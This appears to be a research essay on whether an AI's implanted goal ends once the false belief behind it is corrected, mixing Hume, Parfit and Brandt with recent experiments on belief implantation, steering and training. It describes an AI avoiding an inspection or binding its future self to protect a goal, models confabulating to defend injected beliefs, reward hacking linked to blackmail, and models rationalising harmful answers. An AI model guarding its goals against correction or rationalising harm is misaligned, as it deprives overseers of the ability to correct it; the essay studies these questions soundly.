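The proof compares choosing now with looking first and choosing afterwards. Let *V*(*a*) be the expected value of an option *a* on the agent's present evidence, and let *V*(*a* | *r*) be its expected value after a result *r*, which has probability *P*(*r*). Then:

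Σ *P*(*r*) × max *V*(*a* | *r*) ≥ max *V*(*a*)

The right-hand side is the value of the best option now. The left-hand side is the average value the agent gets if it sees the result first and then picks the best option. Looking removes none of the options, so the agent can always do what it would have done without looking. The left side is larger if some result would make a different option better, and otherwise the two sides are equal.

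With the earlier figures and a *p* of 0.9, the AI runs the coolers, which is worth 90. Suppose it can first run a free and conclusive test. There is a 0.9 chance that the test shows the orchids to be delicate, in which case the AI runs the coolers and gets 90, and a 0.1 chance that it shows them to be hardy, in which case the AI leaves the coolers off and gets 100. The average is 91, so the AI gains 1 on average by running the test.

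The test gives the same gain when the goal is conditional. If a cool greenhouse is worth 100 when the orchids are delicate and nothing otherwise, the test raises the expected value from 80 to 81. In both cases the AI has no reason to avoid the truth, because it would lose its temperature goal only if cooling wasted electricity by its present values.

But the AI also has very little reason to seek the truth. The most it can gain is the cost of cooling multiplied by the probability that the orchids are hardy, which is only 0.1 when *p* is 0.99. Real tests are also not fully conclusive. When *p* is 0.9, a trial on one plant is worth nothing to the AI, because it would go on cooling whether the plant lived or died. In a trial on two plants, there is about an 11% chance that both survive, which would make it worth turning the coolers off, but the expected gain is only about 0.19. If the AI cares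 about the two plants it would be risking, it won't run the trial. An AI with nothing against the truth can therefore keep a firmly implanted belief, because checking seems pointless to it.

Good's result also depends on the agent reasoning properly from whatever it finds. An AI that knew that web pages easily swayed it could have a reason to avoid some of them, even if its goal were derivative.

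### When the truth would cost the AI its goal

A man loves a singer's records for their own sake, but he suspects he would stop loving them if he learned that the singer had been cruel to his own family. He might leave a new biography of the singer unread, because he wants to enjoy the records whatever the singer was like and can see that the book might stop him.

An AI could be in a similar position if its belief about orchids merely causes its goal to continue. Suppose a cool greenhouse is worth 50 to it whether or not the orchids are hardy, and an inspection has a 30% chance of ending the desire by showing that they are. If the desire ended, the AI would let the greenhouse warm up, which is worth 0 by its present values. It therefore expects 0.7 × 50 = 35 if it inspects the orchids, 15 less than the 50 it expects if it doesn't.

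Good's theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the agent will keep the same values after looking. Here the AI has a reason to avoid the inspection, and would accept a loss of up to 15 to prevent it. It would still allow the inspection if that brought more than 15 in other benefits, such as finding a dangerous fault in the coolers.

The reasoning resembles Bostrom's argument that agents have a reason to protect their final goals. Steve Omohundro had already argued much the same about rational agents in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). In his example, someone alters an agent that loves books so that it enjoys burning them, which would be a disaster by the agent's original values. If learning a fact could change an agent's goal as surely as tampering could, the agent would have the same reason to avoid learning the fact as it has to prevent tampering.

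However, Omohundro's ideal agent would not have this problem. New information changes its beliefs but not its values, so only tampering threatens them. An AI with a motive for ignorance must be far from ideal in one respect, since learning about orchids can accidentally destroy one of its intrinsic values. It must also be sophisticated enough to foresee this and plan around it.

The AI's motive to avoid the inspection also depends on it having some doubt about its belief. If the inspection is conclusive, a 30% chance of losing the desire means that the AI is only 70% sure the orchids are delicate. If it were 90% sure, its expected loss from the inspection would be 5, and at 99% only 0.5. An AI that was certain would expect the inspection to confirm its belief and would have no reason to avoid it. So the motive weakens as the AI becomes more confident, and it is serious only in an AI that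 already has considerable doubt.

Even then, staying ignorant may not be the AI's best plan. If it can lock the coolers on before the inspection, the greenhouse will stay cool whatever happens to its desire, so it loses nothing by looking. It has a reason to avoid the truth only if it can't bind its future self like this, or if doing so has greater drawbacks than avoiding the inspection.

All this applies to a real model only if the model knows that its goal depends on the belief. Current evidence suggests that such self-knowledge is limited. *Believe It or Not* told models that they had recently been finetuned on something false and asked them what it was. Models trained with the paper's final method could almost never name it in a single answer, though a conversation with a second model helped. A model that named the belief would still have to work out which of its goals depended on it.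 Training may make this easier. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced *introspection adapters*, which train a language model to report behaviours it learned during finetuning.

The model would also have to have goals for what happens after the inspection. A system that only tries to answer the present question well has no future goal to protect. An AI that runs a greenhouse for months might have one, but being given a long task does not by itself show that it plans that far ahead for goals of its own.

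If the greenhouse AI argued at length that its orchids were delicate, this would be weak evidence that it had this motive, because a model can defend a firm belief without it. The models in these experiments stubbornly defended their implanted claims and explained away contradictions, although the researchers had given them no goal that depended on cakes baking at 450°F. They also kept to some false claims when doing so would cause harm, which worked against a goal they did have.

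A better test would offer the AI the result of another nursery's finished trial, so that looking put no plants at risk. An AI that cools for the orchids' sake should accept the result if it has to give up nothing to see it, but an AI that is protecting its desire should decline, or even give something up to avoid seeing it. The second AI should stop being reluctant once it is allowed to lock the coolers on before looking. None of the experiments described here tested for this pattern.

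## Whether the goal ends once the belief is corrected

Suppose the greenhouse AI runs its trial, the plants survive, and it becomes convinced that its orchids are hardy. According to Hume, the goal should then end at once, "without any opposition". This is a claim about how minds work, so observation can prove it wrong. In people, the evidence against it is strong for emotions but less clear for desires.

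### Fears and motives that outlast their reasons

A passenger may know the accident figures, sincerely judge that flying is safe, and still be afraid at take-off. In *The Significance of Recalcitrant Emotion* (2003), the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson call an emotion *recalcitrant* when it persists despite the person's conflicting judgment. To explain this, they suggest that fear, anger and some other emotions come from fairly separate mental mechanisms, which can respond to signs of danger or insult without a considered judgment.

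Hume described a similar case earlier in the *Treatise*. A man hanging from a high tower in an iron cage can't help trembling when he looks down, although he knows he is perfectly safe. Hume thought the depth strikes the man's imagination too strongly for the cage's solidity to cancel its effect. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that passions yield the moment we perceive a falsehood. Hume could say that the fear rests on what the man imagines and not on what he believes. But then correcting a belief will not always remove a fear that seems to rest on it.

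But a feeling can persist without guiding behaviour. A passenger may be afraid throughout a flight she freely chose to take, so her goal of avoiding planes has lapsed even though her fear hasn't. Recalcitrant emotions count against Hume's claim about goals only when they change behaviour, as when someone who judges flying to be safe still drives for two days to avoid it.

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the psychologist Gordon Allport called a motive *functionally autonomous* when it now operates independently of the purpose that first produced it. In one of his cases, a man who first went to sea to earn a living still longs for the sea years later, when he is a wealthy banker. In another, a good workman keeps taking pains over his work when his income no longer depends on it. Hubin's woman who turns on taps for its own sake also has such a motive.

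The banker's belief that he needed to sail for a living was true at first. He has since given it up, but his longing remains. In that respect he is like an AI that has learned its orchids don't need the cold and still wants the greenhouse cool.

### Whether the old desire survived

A defender of Hume can reply that the banker no longer has the desire he started with. As a young man he wanted to sail for money, and that derivative desire ended when he became rich. By then he had come to want the sea for its own sake. On this view, the correction removed the one desire that depended on the belief, without resistance, and left another desire for the same thing.

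This reply is plausible for the banker, but if every desire that survives a correction is treated as new, no observation could count against Hume's claim. The reply needs evidence of the new desire beyond the fact that a desire survived. For example, if the banker would have sailed without pay in his last year as a sailor, he already wanted the sea for its own sake before the money stopped mattering. A nursery could look for similar evidence by testing whether the AI cools an empty greenhouse before anyone corrects its belief about the orchids.

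Sometimes only a habit survives after the belief is corrected. If the coolers break, an AI with only the habit will keep sending them the "on" command, whereas one that still wanted the greenhouse cool would lower the blinds.

The reply is less convincing for the frightened passenger. She may be on her first flight, so she has no habit, and she doesn't value staying on the ground for its own sake. Hume does allow for passions that don't depend on calculation. He listed instincts "originally implanted in our natures", including resentment and the love of life, and observed that an immediate threat greatly increases fear. He could therefore class her fear as an instinct that the noise and the height trigger directly. But he would then be conceding that part of a mind can keep responding to a cue whatever the rest of it has learned. An edited network could easily contain such a part, linking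 the thermometer reading directly to the coolers.

### Models that drift off course and restart

Activation steering offers a simple way to test whether a model can recover from an edit while the edit is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain ordinary things while steering them towards an unrelated subject. In one trial, they steered Llama-3.3-70B towards positions of the human body as it explained how to calculate a probability. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a reasonable explanation, apart from a stray reference to a law of optics.

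Such recoveries were rare. Over 4,877 trials, Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. Four smaller models did so in less than 1%. The model never restarted in 7,892 trials without steering, so the steering provoked the restarts. When the researchers added an instruction to stop and get back on track after noticing any drift, Llama restarted in 31.7% of trials and improved in 14.8%. The instruction made the model try more often, but each attempt was about as likely to succeed as before.

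McKenzie and colleagues then tested whether the model was detecting the steering itself. They gave the opening of its off-topic answers to the same model without steering, as though it had written them, and let it continue. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. In comparable trials with steering, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts helped. So the model can detect the problem from the text alone, and steering makes recovery harder.

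Another control concerned what keeps the model on topic after it restarts. One explanation is that a language model tends to continue in the same vein as the text just before. The researchers took 447 recoveries and scored how relevant the following text was under three conditions, all with the steering still on:

| What the steered model continues from | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| No on-topic text | 8.7 |
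| An on-topic passage of matching length, written without steering | 30.4 |
| Its own correction | 54.5 |

Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The researchers could not explain the other half. The words of a correction may be a stronger cue than ordinary on-topic text, or making the correction may activate other parts of the network.

If an engineer had steered the greenhouse AI towards cooling, the steering would stay on after the AI learned the truth about orchids. The AI might turn the coolers off and then drift back to using them, so it would have to keep noticing its mistake. The steering would oppose the correction, but as a constant push from outside rather than a passion in Hume's sense. The experiment counted only recoveries that the model stated, so it could have missed recoveries the model didn't mention.

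### Models that hear the truth and carry on

Six reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters did worse in an experiment by an independent researcher. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) gave the models a false belief about what the user had just asked for. A user might ask for a haiku about a cellphone while the model believed the request was for one about a quark. Ou then added various warnings to the prompt. The table shows the results for the four models whose final haikus could be scored clearly, with 96 answers for each warning.

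| Warning | False topic only | Both topics | True topic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| The true topic, by name | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| An instruction to re-read the request | 77% | 13% | 4% |
| A vague remark that something is off | 80% | 10% | 4% |

The remaining answers either were about neither topic or contained no haiku. Even a warning that named the true topic almost never brought the model cleanly back to it. In the smallest model that Ou examined closely, 46% of the reasoning after this warning included a story that the user had made a mistake or changed their mind. In one case, the user had asked for a haiku about blockchain. The model decided that the user had probably wanted blockchain but written "mitochondria" by mistake, and then wrote about mitochondria anyway.

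Most of these models never accepted the correction, so they are not examples of a goal surviving it. They still believed that the user had asked for the false topic, so the greenhouse argument would have failed at step 2, before the question of whether the goal lapses arose.

Another of Ou's tests is more relevant to step 3. The false belief was that the user had told the model to write in French, to reply with a sonnet, or not to write a haiku. When the user asked, "Are you sure that's what I asked?", the model defended what it had done. When the user stated the real request, the model followed it in all three cases. But its reasoning still treated the false instruction as real and explained the correction as the user changing their mind. Ou reports one answer per case from one small model, so these results only show that this can happen.

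In these cases the behaviour ended and the false belief survived, which is the reverse of what happened to Allport's banker. The greenhouse AI might do the same. If a gardener tells it the orchids are hardy, it may take this as a polite order to save electricity. It would then switch off the coolers while still believing the plants are in danger. The gardener would think the correction had worked, but the AI may start cooling again when a new gardener arrives who hasn't given the order.

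Ou also examined the internal workings of two of the models. Attention is the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier words, and after the edit, attention to the word naming the true topic was two to three times its usual level. Blocking that attention didn't change what the edited models wrote, although it ruined the answer in unedited models. A network can therefore process a correction without the correction affecting its output.

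Beliefs that a model holds only because of messages in its context are easier to remove than beliefs trained into its weights. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) describes AI agents that had to schedule a meeting through shared message boards, where hostile agents falsely claimed that one participant was travelling all week. In 220 cases where an agent had accepted the claim, it repeated the falsehood in 58% of answers when asked again with the full conversation, but in only 2% when the researchers deleted the messages that supported it. When they deleted only the most influential message, the rate was still 50%, because other messages repeated the claim. Other beliefs with several supports may likewise survive the loss of any one of them. But a belief trained into the weights has no message to delete. The agents also only had to answer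 a question about the belief, and had no goal that depended on it.

The experiments by Ou and by McKenzie and colleagues changed a topic or a task within a short exchange. Neither tested whether a model given a lasting goal would still pursue it after the belief behind the goal was corrected.

### How training can leave a reason idle

Training rewards what a network does, however the network arrives at it. Suppose the greenhouse AI could either recall that the orchids die above 20°C and decide to cool the greenhouse to protect them, or react directly to a high thermometer reading. If the orchids are always present during training and the AI always believes they are delicate, both processes lead to the same action and earn the same reward, so training may strengthen either or both. If it strengthens the direct reaction enough, the AI will keep cooling even after it stops believing the orchids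 are delicate.

The AI may separately learn to say that it is cooling for the orchids. This reason is *idle* if the AI seems to state it sincerely but would behave the same way without it.

An experiment with a fictional shipping company suggests that a small change in training can separate a goal from the belief behind it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained the model GLM-4.5-Air on documents about dispatchers who followed an egalitarian charter when assigning ships to trade routes. They then trained it on 8,192 examples of assignments in which the same ship suited both the charter and the pursuit of profit. When different ships later suited each, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones that favoured profit over the charter, the model followed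 the charter only 13% of the time.

In conversation, however, the two models were hard to tell apart. They recalled the charter about equally well and were about equally likely to state a preference for following rules over making a profit. In a related experiment, Baines and colleagues trained another model with reinforcement learning, and it sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its written reasoning before choosing the profitable ship. This is only an analogy for the greenhouse, because the charter is a set of principles and not a factual belief. But it shows that a model can keep its stated reason in full while its behaviour follows something else.

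Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained three versions of a small OpenAI model on the same five rules but varied the reason for following them. The rules included being honest, favouring America and preferring certain cheeses. The first version learned the rules without a reason. The second learned that the rules were binding because its constitution, the document describing its intended character, assigned them. The third learned to derive the other four rules from the one about America. When asked to explain their choices, the second version cited its constitution and the third cited benefits to America, as intended. But after further training that rewarded breaking some of the rules, the reasons made little difference to how the models behaved.

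Later reinforcement learning often weakened the models' preference for America, while their preference for the cheeses mostly survived. In the third version, the cheeses were supposed to matter only because of America. If the preference for the cheeses had depended on the preference for America, one would expect both to fade together. This is only weak evidence that it didn't, because Khursheed and colleagues trained each version once and were not testing whether one preference depended on the other.

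Their results also suggest that a model's reasons can adapt to its behaviour. When training rewarded the models for answering harmful requests, they argued before 92% of their harmful answers that their rules didn't apply, in one case because the weapon was small. The original model, after the same training, argued this way before 34% of its harmful answers. A greenhouse AI that had lost its belief about orchids might similarly keep the coolers on for a new reason, such as that warmth encourages fungus.

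A correction could itself create an idle belief. Models that learn to reward hack tend to become misaligned in other ways too, such as being willing to blackmail people, unless their instructions during training present hacking as acceptable. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether training on documents beforehand could also prevent this, by changing what a model associates with hacking. They finetuned Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents presenting hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model then endorsed this view in answers to direct questions, in related tasks and in debates. But when reinforcement learning taught it to hack, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents.

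Documents did work when the association was new. A model that had learned to link reward hacking with particular ethical views came to hold those views after it learned to hack. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents form new associations well but override existing ones poorly. Correcting an implanted belief with more documents requires overriding an association that the first documents created. The AI might then report that its orchids are hardy, pass every test of that belief, and keep cooling because of the association it learned first.

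### Whether teaching reasons ties the goal to them

Some developers now train models on the reasons for good behaviour as well as on the behaviour, and the reasons clearly affect what the models learn. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) taught two copies of a small model different reasons for the same taste in cheese. One copy learned from documents in which the favoured cheeses were good because they were affordable, and the other from documents in which they were good because they were American. Both copies then learned from the same conversations, in which an assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

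Since the conversations were identical, the difference must come from the reasons. In another of their experiments, explaining the values behind safety rules made models less likely to reinterpret those rules to justify harm. The rate fell from 20% to 2% in one model and from 6% to zero in another. Khursheed and colleagues found that reasons made little difference, but they applied reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking the rules, which may have overwhelmed the effect.

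Anthropic has found something similar in Claude. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from taking harmful actions, such as blackmail, in fictional dilemmas. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant that didn't take the harmful action reduced the rate of such actions from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant gave thoughtful advice to users facing their own dilemmas, worked just as well.

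It is unclear how long such effects last. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents about Claude's constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear once the model learned to reason at length.

All of these studies tested whether a reason helps a model extend its behaviour to new situations, not whether the behaviour would stop if the reason turned out to be false. Someone could test the second question by convincing Li and colleagues' first model that Brie had become cheaper than cream cheese. If the model liked cream cheese because of the price, it should switch to Brie. If the reason had only guided what it learned, and the conversations had then made it like cream cheese for its own sake, it should stay with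 cream cheese.

Højmark and colleagues' experiment on o3 is the best evidence that trained behaviour can still depend on a belief. The late copy mostly kept its promise once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so heavy reinforcement had not turned promise-breaking into a habit. This may be because its training covered many tasks in which different actions earned the reward, so working out what the grader rewarded was more successful than repeating any one action. An AI that practises only cooling one greenhouse is more likely to learn just the action. If this is right, an implanted goal is most likely to end when its supporting belief is corrected if the AI has had to pursue that goal in many different ways.

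### An experiment that would separate belief from practice

Researchers could test Hume's claim directly on a model by training the same behaviour with and without a supporting belief, then correcting the belief in both cases. Some recent work comes close to parts of this experiment. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compares two ways of training models to assert the same twelve false facts, called "instructed-false" and "immersive-false". For every fact, instructed-false training led to more misaligned answers on one standard set of questions, so the way a model acquires a behaviour can matter even when the behaviour is the same. *Propensities Please* (2026) uses synthetic documents to expose models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. It is unclear whether anyone has yet corrected an implanted belief that supports a trained goal and measured how much of the goal remains.

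For the greenhouse, the experiment could run as follows:

1. Take two copies of a model that already cares about the plants in its charge. Finetune copy A on documents in which the hybrid orchid in Greenhouse 7 dies above 20°C, and copy B on as many documents in which it tolerates heat.
2. Train both copies to run the coolers, using the same examples and giving no reasons, until they cool equally often.
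3. Make two versions of each copy. Finetune one version on reports of trials in which the hybrid thrives at 23°C, and the other on reports about an unrelated plant.
4. Check what each version now believes about the hybrid, including in tasks that rely on the fact indirectly. Then measure how often each one cools the greenhouse.

Copy B needs its own documents about the hybrid because it might otherwise guess from the cooling that the plant was delicate, and so acquire the supporting belief without anyone noticing. The reports about an unrelated plant show how much cooling is lost through further training of any kind. Let *A*₀ and *B*₀ be the rates of cooling after those reports, and *A*₁ and *B*₁ the rates after the reports about the hybrid. The part of the goal that depends on the belief is then:

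(*A*₀ − *A*₁) − (*B*₀ − *B*₁)

Suppose copy A cools on 90% of hot days after the unrelated reports and 30% after the reports about the hybrid, while copy B goes from 90% to 85%. Copy A's drop is 60 percentage points and copy B's is 5, so the result is 55 points. The 30% that remains in copy A is what its practice would sustain without the belief. If Hume is right and copy A's cooling was purely derivative, almost nothing should remain. If the result is close to zero even though copy A now believes that the hybrid is hardy, the belief was not driving the cooling.

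Researchers could repeat the experiment with different amounts of practice in the second step. If motives become autonomous through exercise, as they seem to have done for Allport's workman, the correction should have less effect as practice increases. Researchers could also give one group varied practice, with blinds, vents and shade cloth as well as coolers, to test whether variety keeps the goal dependent on its reason.

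The correction in the third step might itself be shallow, for the reason that Jose and Stastny's results suggest. Researchers could avoid this by using the model that Sutradhar and Roger trained, for other purposes, to believe whatever fact appears in a marked part of its prompt. They could train it to cool while the false claim about the hybrid is in the prompt, then remove the claim. Removing the claim would not change the weights, so the correction could not accidentally overwrite the goal. But the model might have learned to cool whenever it saw those particular words, so the claim would have to appear in many different wordings during training. The model also sometimes treats the fact as an instruction, as Ou's model did with the user's correction.

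If copy A stops cooling, researchers could move a plant into Greenhouse 7 that does die above 20°C. Copy A should start the coolers again for the new plant if it stopped because it learned that the hybrid was hardy. If the reports had only damaged its ability to run the coolers, or taught it that cooling is unwelcome, it would leave them off.

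## Whether correcting the belief counts as criticism of the goal

Suppose the greenhouse AI passes the last of those tests. It stopped cooling when it learned that its orchids were hardy, and it starts again when the nursery brings in a plant that isn't. It has clearly learned something about orchids, but step 4 of the greenhouse argument requires more, because rejecting a goal by reasoning seems to involve finding something wrong with it.

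The answer affects how many implanted goals an AI could reason its way out of. If the AI has only learned a fact about orchids, it lost its goal because the goal happened to depend on a belief about them, and the same kind of reasoning would never remove a purely final goal. If facts can count against a goal directly, an AI might be able to reject a final goal too.

### Learning a fact and changing a plan

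When two plants survived at 23°C, the AI revised its estimate of the danger to its orchids, but what it wanted did not change. Likewise, the traveller who learns that the 9:40 doesn't stop at York would say that she had been wrong about the train. Saying that her wish to catch it had been wrong too seems to add nothing. Hume took much the same view, placing the fault in the judgment and not in the passion.

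Hubin broadly agrees, but he is stricter about which judgments matter. He thinks an honest mistake is no ground for criticising a desire, so he counts a desire as irrational only if it rests on an irrational belief. His example is someone who wants to wear a garlic necklace because of an irrational belief in vampires. He adds that only derivative desires can be irrational in this way. So if an AI cooled hardy orchids because it had drawn a sensible but false conclusion from misleading documents, that belief would not make its goal irrational.

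Hubin rejects Hume's argument that only something that represents the world can be contrary to reason. He imagines a gambler who cares only about winning and knows that each result is independent of the others, but bets as though they were connected. The gambler has no irrational beliefs about the game, yet Hubin thinks that both his betting and his desire to bet this way can be judged irrational. On this view, a desire can be irrational without an irrational belief behind it.

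Smith's *Reason and Desire* (1988) makes a similar point. A man wants a gin and tonic, so he wants to drink from a glass that, unknown to him, contains gin and petrol. Hume can explain what is wrong with this desire, because it rests on a false belief about the glass. But suppose someone wants to buy a Picasso, believes that the painting in front of him is one, and has no desire to buy it. There may be nothing wrong with his beliefs, so the failure must be in his desires. Smith concludes that there is a norm of reason for desires as well as for beliefs: someone who wants an end, and believes that something is a means to it, ought to want the means. Smith admits that this norm needs refining, because he himself wants money and believes he could get it by killing his wife for the insurance, but he isn't irrational for having no desire to kill her.

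Smith's norm is about adopting a means, but a matching norm about giving one up seems equally plausible. An AI would violate it if it wanted the greenhouse cool only for the orchids' sake, learned that they were hardy, and still wanted to pay for cooling. Its belief would now be correct, so the fault would have to be in the goal. A derivative goal is therefore open to this criticism only if the AI keeps it after the belief is corrected.

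This norm still judges one desire by its relation to another, so it doesn't apply to a purely final goal. Hubin denies that a final desire could be so irrational that it gave its owner no reason to act on it. He does allow a milder criticism, that wanting to watch the late show every night may be irrational if it gets in the way of things that matter more to you. Similarly, an AI with a final goal of keeping Greenhouse 7 cool might spend the watering money on cooling. It would then have a reason to get rid of the goal, perhaps by asking the engineers to reverse the edit. But until they did, the goal would still give it some reason to run the coolers.

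### What the AI corrects from

Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, generalizes the idea behind these arguments. He argues that reasoning can change a desire only if a desire is already among the premises, a principle he calls "Desire Out? Desire In!" *Précis of Humean Nature* (Sinhababu, 2018) sets out a later version that also covers how desires end. Reasoning creates a desire for a means by combining a desire for an end with the belief that the means would make the end more likely. It removes the desire for the means only by breaking up such a combination.

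On this account, the trial ended the greenhouse AI's desire to cool only because the AI cared about its orchids. An AI that didn't care about orchids could believe the same results and have no reason to adjust the coolers.

The correction therefore relies on a deeper goal that the AI still has. Suppose an edit replaced everything the AI wanted for its own sake with the single goal of keeping Greenhouse 7 cool. The AI would then have no deeper goal that could give it a reason to correct this one. It might reason well about when to lower the blinds, but facts about orchids, electricity bills or the gardeners would matter to it only if they helped it control the temperature.

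If the edit left the AI's other goals in place, one of them might concern its own goals, such as wanting to have only the goals its developers intended. If the AI then learned that an intruder had implanted the temperature goal, it could conclude that it should get rid of that goal, even if the goal were purely final. Sinhababu's thesis allows this, because one of the premises is a desire. But the reasoning gives the AI only a desire to lose the goal, which may not be enough to remove it, just as smokers may still want cigarettes when they want to stop wanting them.

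Other lapses involve even less criticism. An AI with a conditional goal can keep it after the trial, because it has learned only that the condition doesn't hold. If the belief merely sustained the goal through some brute mechanism, losing the belief ends the goal, but the AI hasn't reasoned from one to the other.

Sinhababu defends his thesis as an empirical claim about human beings, not a necessary truth. Much of his evidence comes from feelings. The philosopher Stephen Darwall describes a woman, Roberta, who is shocked to learn how other people suffer and forms a desire to help them, apparently from her beliefs alone. Sinhababu replies that her dismay is evidence that she was already averse to suffering, since beliefs alone don't produce such feelings. Nobody knows how to look for the same evidence in a language model, so the thesis is much less well supported for AI than for humans.

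An AI might work more like the people in Michael Smith's later book *The Moral Problem* (1994). *A Treatise of Humean Nature* (Sinhababu 2008) describes Smith's account as one in which people can ask whether a desire fits into a coherent and unified set. If they come to believe they would not have the desire if fully rational, that belief can remove it without help from another desire. The greenhouse AI might notice that it looks after every plant in the nursery and avoids waste, but wants one greenhouse cold for no reason it can find. Sinhababu objects that this is no longer a Humean theory, because reason could "raise an army of new desires" against those the agent already has.

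Even if an AI did work this way, it could not count on getting rid of the implanted goal, because searching for coherence tends to remove whichever goal fits badly with the rest. If an edit had added dozens of goals that all favoured cold, the AI might instead drop its original concern for its tropical orchids.

### Whether a goal would survive the facts

Richard Brandt proposed a test in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) under which final desires, as well as derivative ones, can count as irrational. In a procedure he called "cognitive psychotherapy", a person repeatedly brings the relevant available information to mind, as vividly as possible and at appropriate times. Brandt counts a desire as irrational if it would not survive this. In Hubin's example, a desire to have children would be irrational if it could not survive repeated, vivid thoughts of dirty diapers and sleepless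 nights.

An implanted goal could fail Brandt's test without resting on any false belief. Suppose the AI wants Greenhouse 7 to be cool for its own sake, but would lose interest after reviewing the year's electricity bills often enough. Its goal is irrational by Brandt's test, even though the AI always knew what cooling cost.

Hubin replies that the test of a desire is whether it *should* survive the facts, not whether it *would*. The investor who wants shares in Megamotors would lose that desire if she learned of the coming crash, and she should lose it, because she wanted the shares only to make money. But someone who wants tripe for dinner might lose his appetite if he kept vividly picturing where tripe comes from, and Hubin sees no reason why this should count against his dinner plans. The man may just be squeamish, and he can eat his tripe without thinking about its origin. Vivid exposure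 to the facts might also happen to affect the brain in a way that destroyed an unrelated desire, and we could not infer from this whether the desire had been rational.

Brandt tried to exclude such accidents by counting information as relevant to a desire only if its content affected that desire and would not affect every desire the same way. Hubin points out that vivid thoughts of Nazi atrocities could meet both conditions and still ruin someone's desire for dinner, while strengthening their desire to oppose fascism.

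This difficulty is serious for a neural network because the closest thing to Brandt's repeated exposure is further training, which can change a goal in many ways. Even the experiment with copies A and B would not by itself show whether the reports about the hybrid had weakened the goal through an association unrelated to any reason for dropping it.

Parfit, in *Rationality and Reasons*, objects that on Brandt's test people's desires may count as rational simply because the people are "incurably insane". In the same way, an engineer could make the AI's goal count as rational by fixing it so firmly that no information would ever shift it. The same goal of keeping a greenhouse at a certain temperature would then be rational or irrational depending on how skilfully the engineer had implanted it.

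The best defence of Brandt is that his test gives people a standard they have reason to care about. He argued that most people prefer to have rational desires, partly because they are uncomfortable when their desires conflict with what they know, and that irrational desires tend to make people worse off. But he conceded that this argument "doesn't work" for someone who doesn't care about happiness or about avoiding such conflict. Hubin can accept all of this, because the reason to have rational desires then comes from other things the person wants. An AI whose only final goal was a cool greenhouse might not care about happiness or about avoiding such conflict.

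### Parfit's smoker

Hume called a passion unreasonable, in a loose sense, when it rests on a false supposition. Parfit thinks this is plainly wrong, because a false belief can be rational. If all the evidence suggests that a medicine will restore your health, wanting to take it is not irrational, even if it turns out not to work.

Parfit also rejects Hubin's view that a desire is irrational when the belief behind it is. He imagines wanting to smoke only because he believes that smoking will protect his health. He holds this belief irrationally, giving more weight to a neighbour who smoked until the age of 100 than to all the evidence that smoking kills. Parfit says that his desire to smoke is nevertheless rational, because he wants to be healthy and thinks smoking will help. If he had instead wanted to smoke because he rationally believed that it would damage his health, his belief would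 be rational and his desire irrational. For Parfit, then, whether a desire is rational depends on the content of the belief behind it, not on how good the evidence for that belief is.

There is a fairly strong objection to this. A belief inferred from an irrational belief is usually irrational too, even if the inference is valid, and it seems natural to treat the desire to smoke the same way. The man's own evidence shows that smoking will harm him, so a friend could reasonably call him foolish for wanting to smoke as well as for what he believes about it. Parfit replies that reasons for belief are distinct from reasons for desire, and that the smoker responds badly only to his reasons for belief.

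For the greenhouse AI, this would mean that wanting to cool its orchids was rational all along, whether its belief about them came from thousands of documents or from a direct edit with no evidence behind it. But Parfit distinguishes whether a desire is rational from whether there is a reason for it, which depends on the facts. If you falsely believe that your hotel is on fire, it may be rational to jump into the canal, although you have no reason to. When the AI learns that its orchids are hardy, it can likewise conclude that it never had a reason to cool them. That conclusion is about the goal as well as the orchids, so it seems fair to call the goal mistaken, though this doesn't show that the AI was ever irrational.

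### Reasons against a final goal

Parfit also thinks that facts can count against a desire that rests on no other desire. In his terms, people have *object-given* reasons to want or not want something, which come from facts about the thing itself or its effects. If one of two ordeals would be more painful, people have a reason to prefer the other, whatever they want now.

Parfit's best-known example of someone with an irrational preference is a man who cares about his future pain in the usual way, unless it will come on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. He has no false beliefs. He knows that the agony will hurt just as much on a Tuesday, that he will be the one who feels it, and that Tuesday is only a division of the calendar. Hume would have to deny that the preference is irrational, since the man has made no mistake about what exists or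 what causes what.

If Parfit is right, an AI could have reasons to give up an implanted goal even if it was purely final. The strength of those reasons would depend on the goal. A goal of hurting the gardeners would be clearly contrary to reason. Cool air in an empty greenhouse seems to have no feature that makes it worth wanting, but the main reason against it is only that it wastes electricity. Parfit calls desires "irrational" only if they are clearly and strongly contrary to reason, and he allows that lesser cases may just be open to criticism. He also exempts instinctive urges such as hunger and thirst, so if an edit gave the AI something like an appetite for cooling, that appetite might not be open to this kind of criticism at all.

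Parfit considers desires produced by hypnosis or brain surgery, an origin quite like an engineer's edit. In his view, acquiring an irrational desire in this way would not show that a person is irrational, but coming to the same desire by calm reflection on the facts would. An AI with an implanted goal could therefore have an irrational goal without having reasoned badly.

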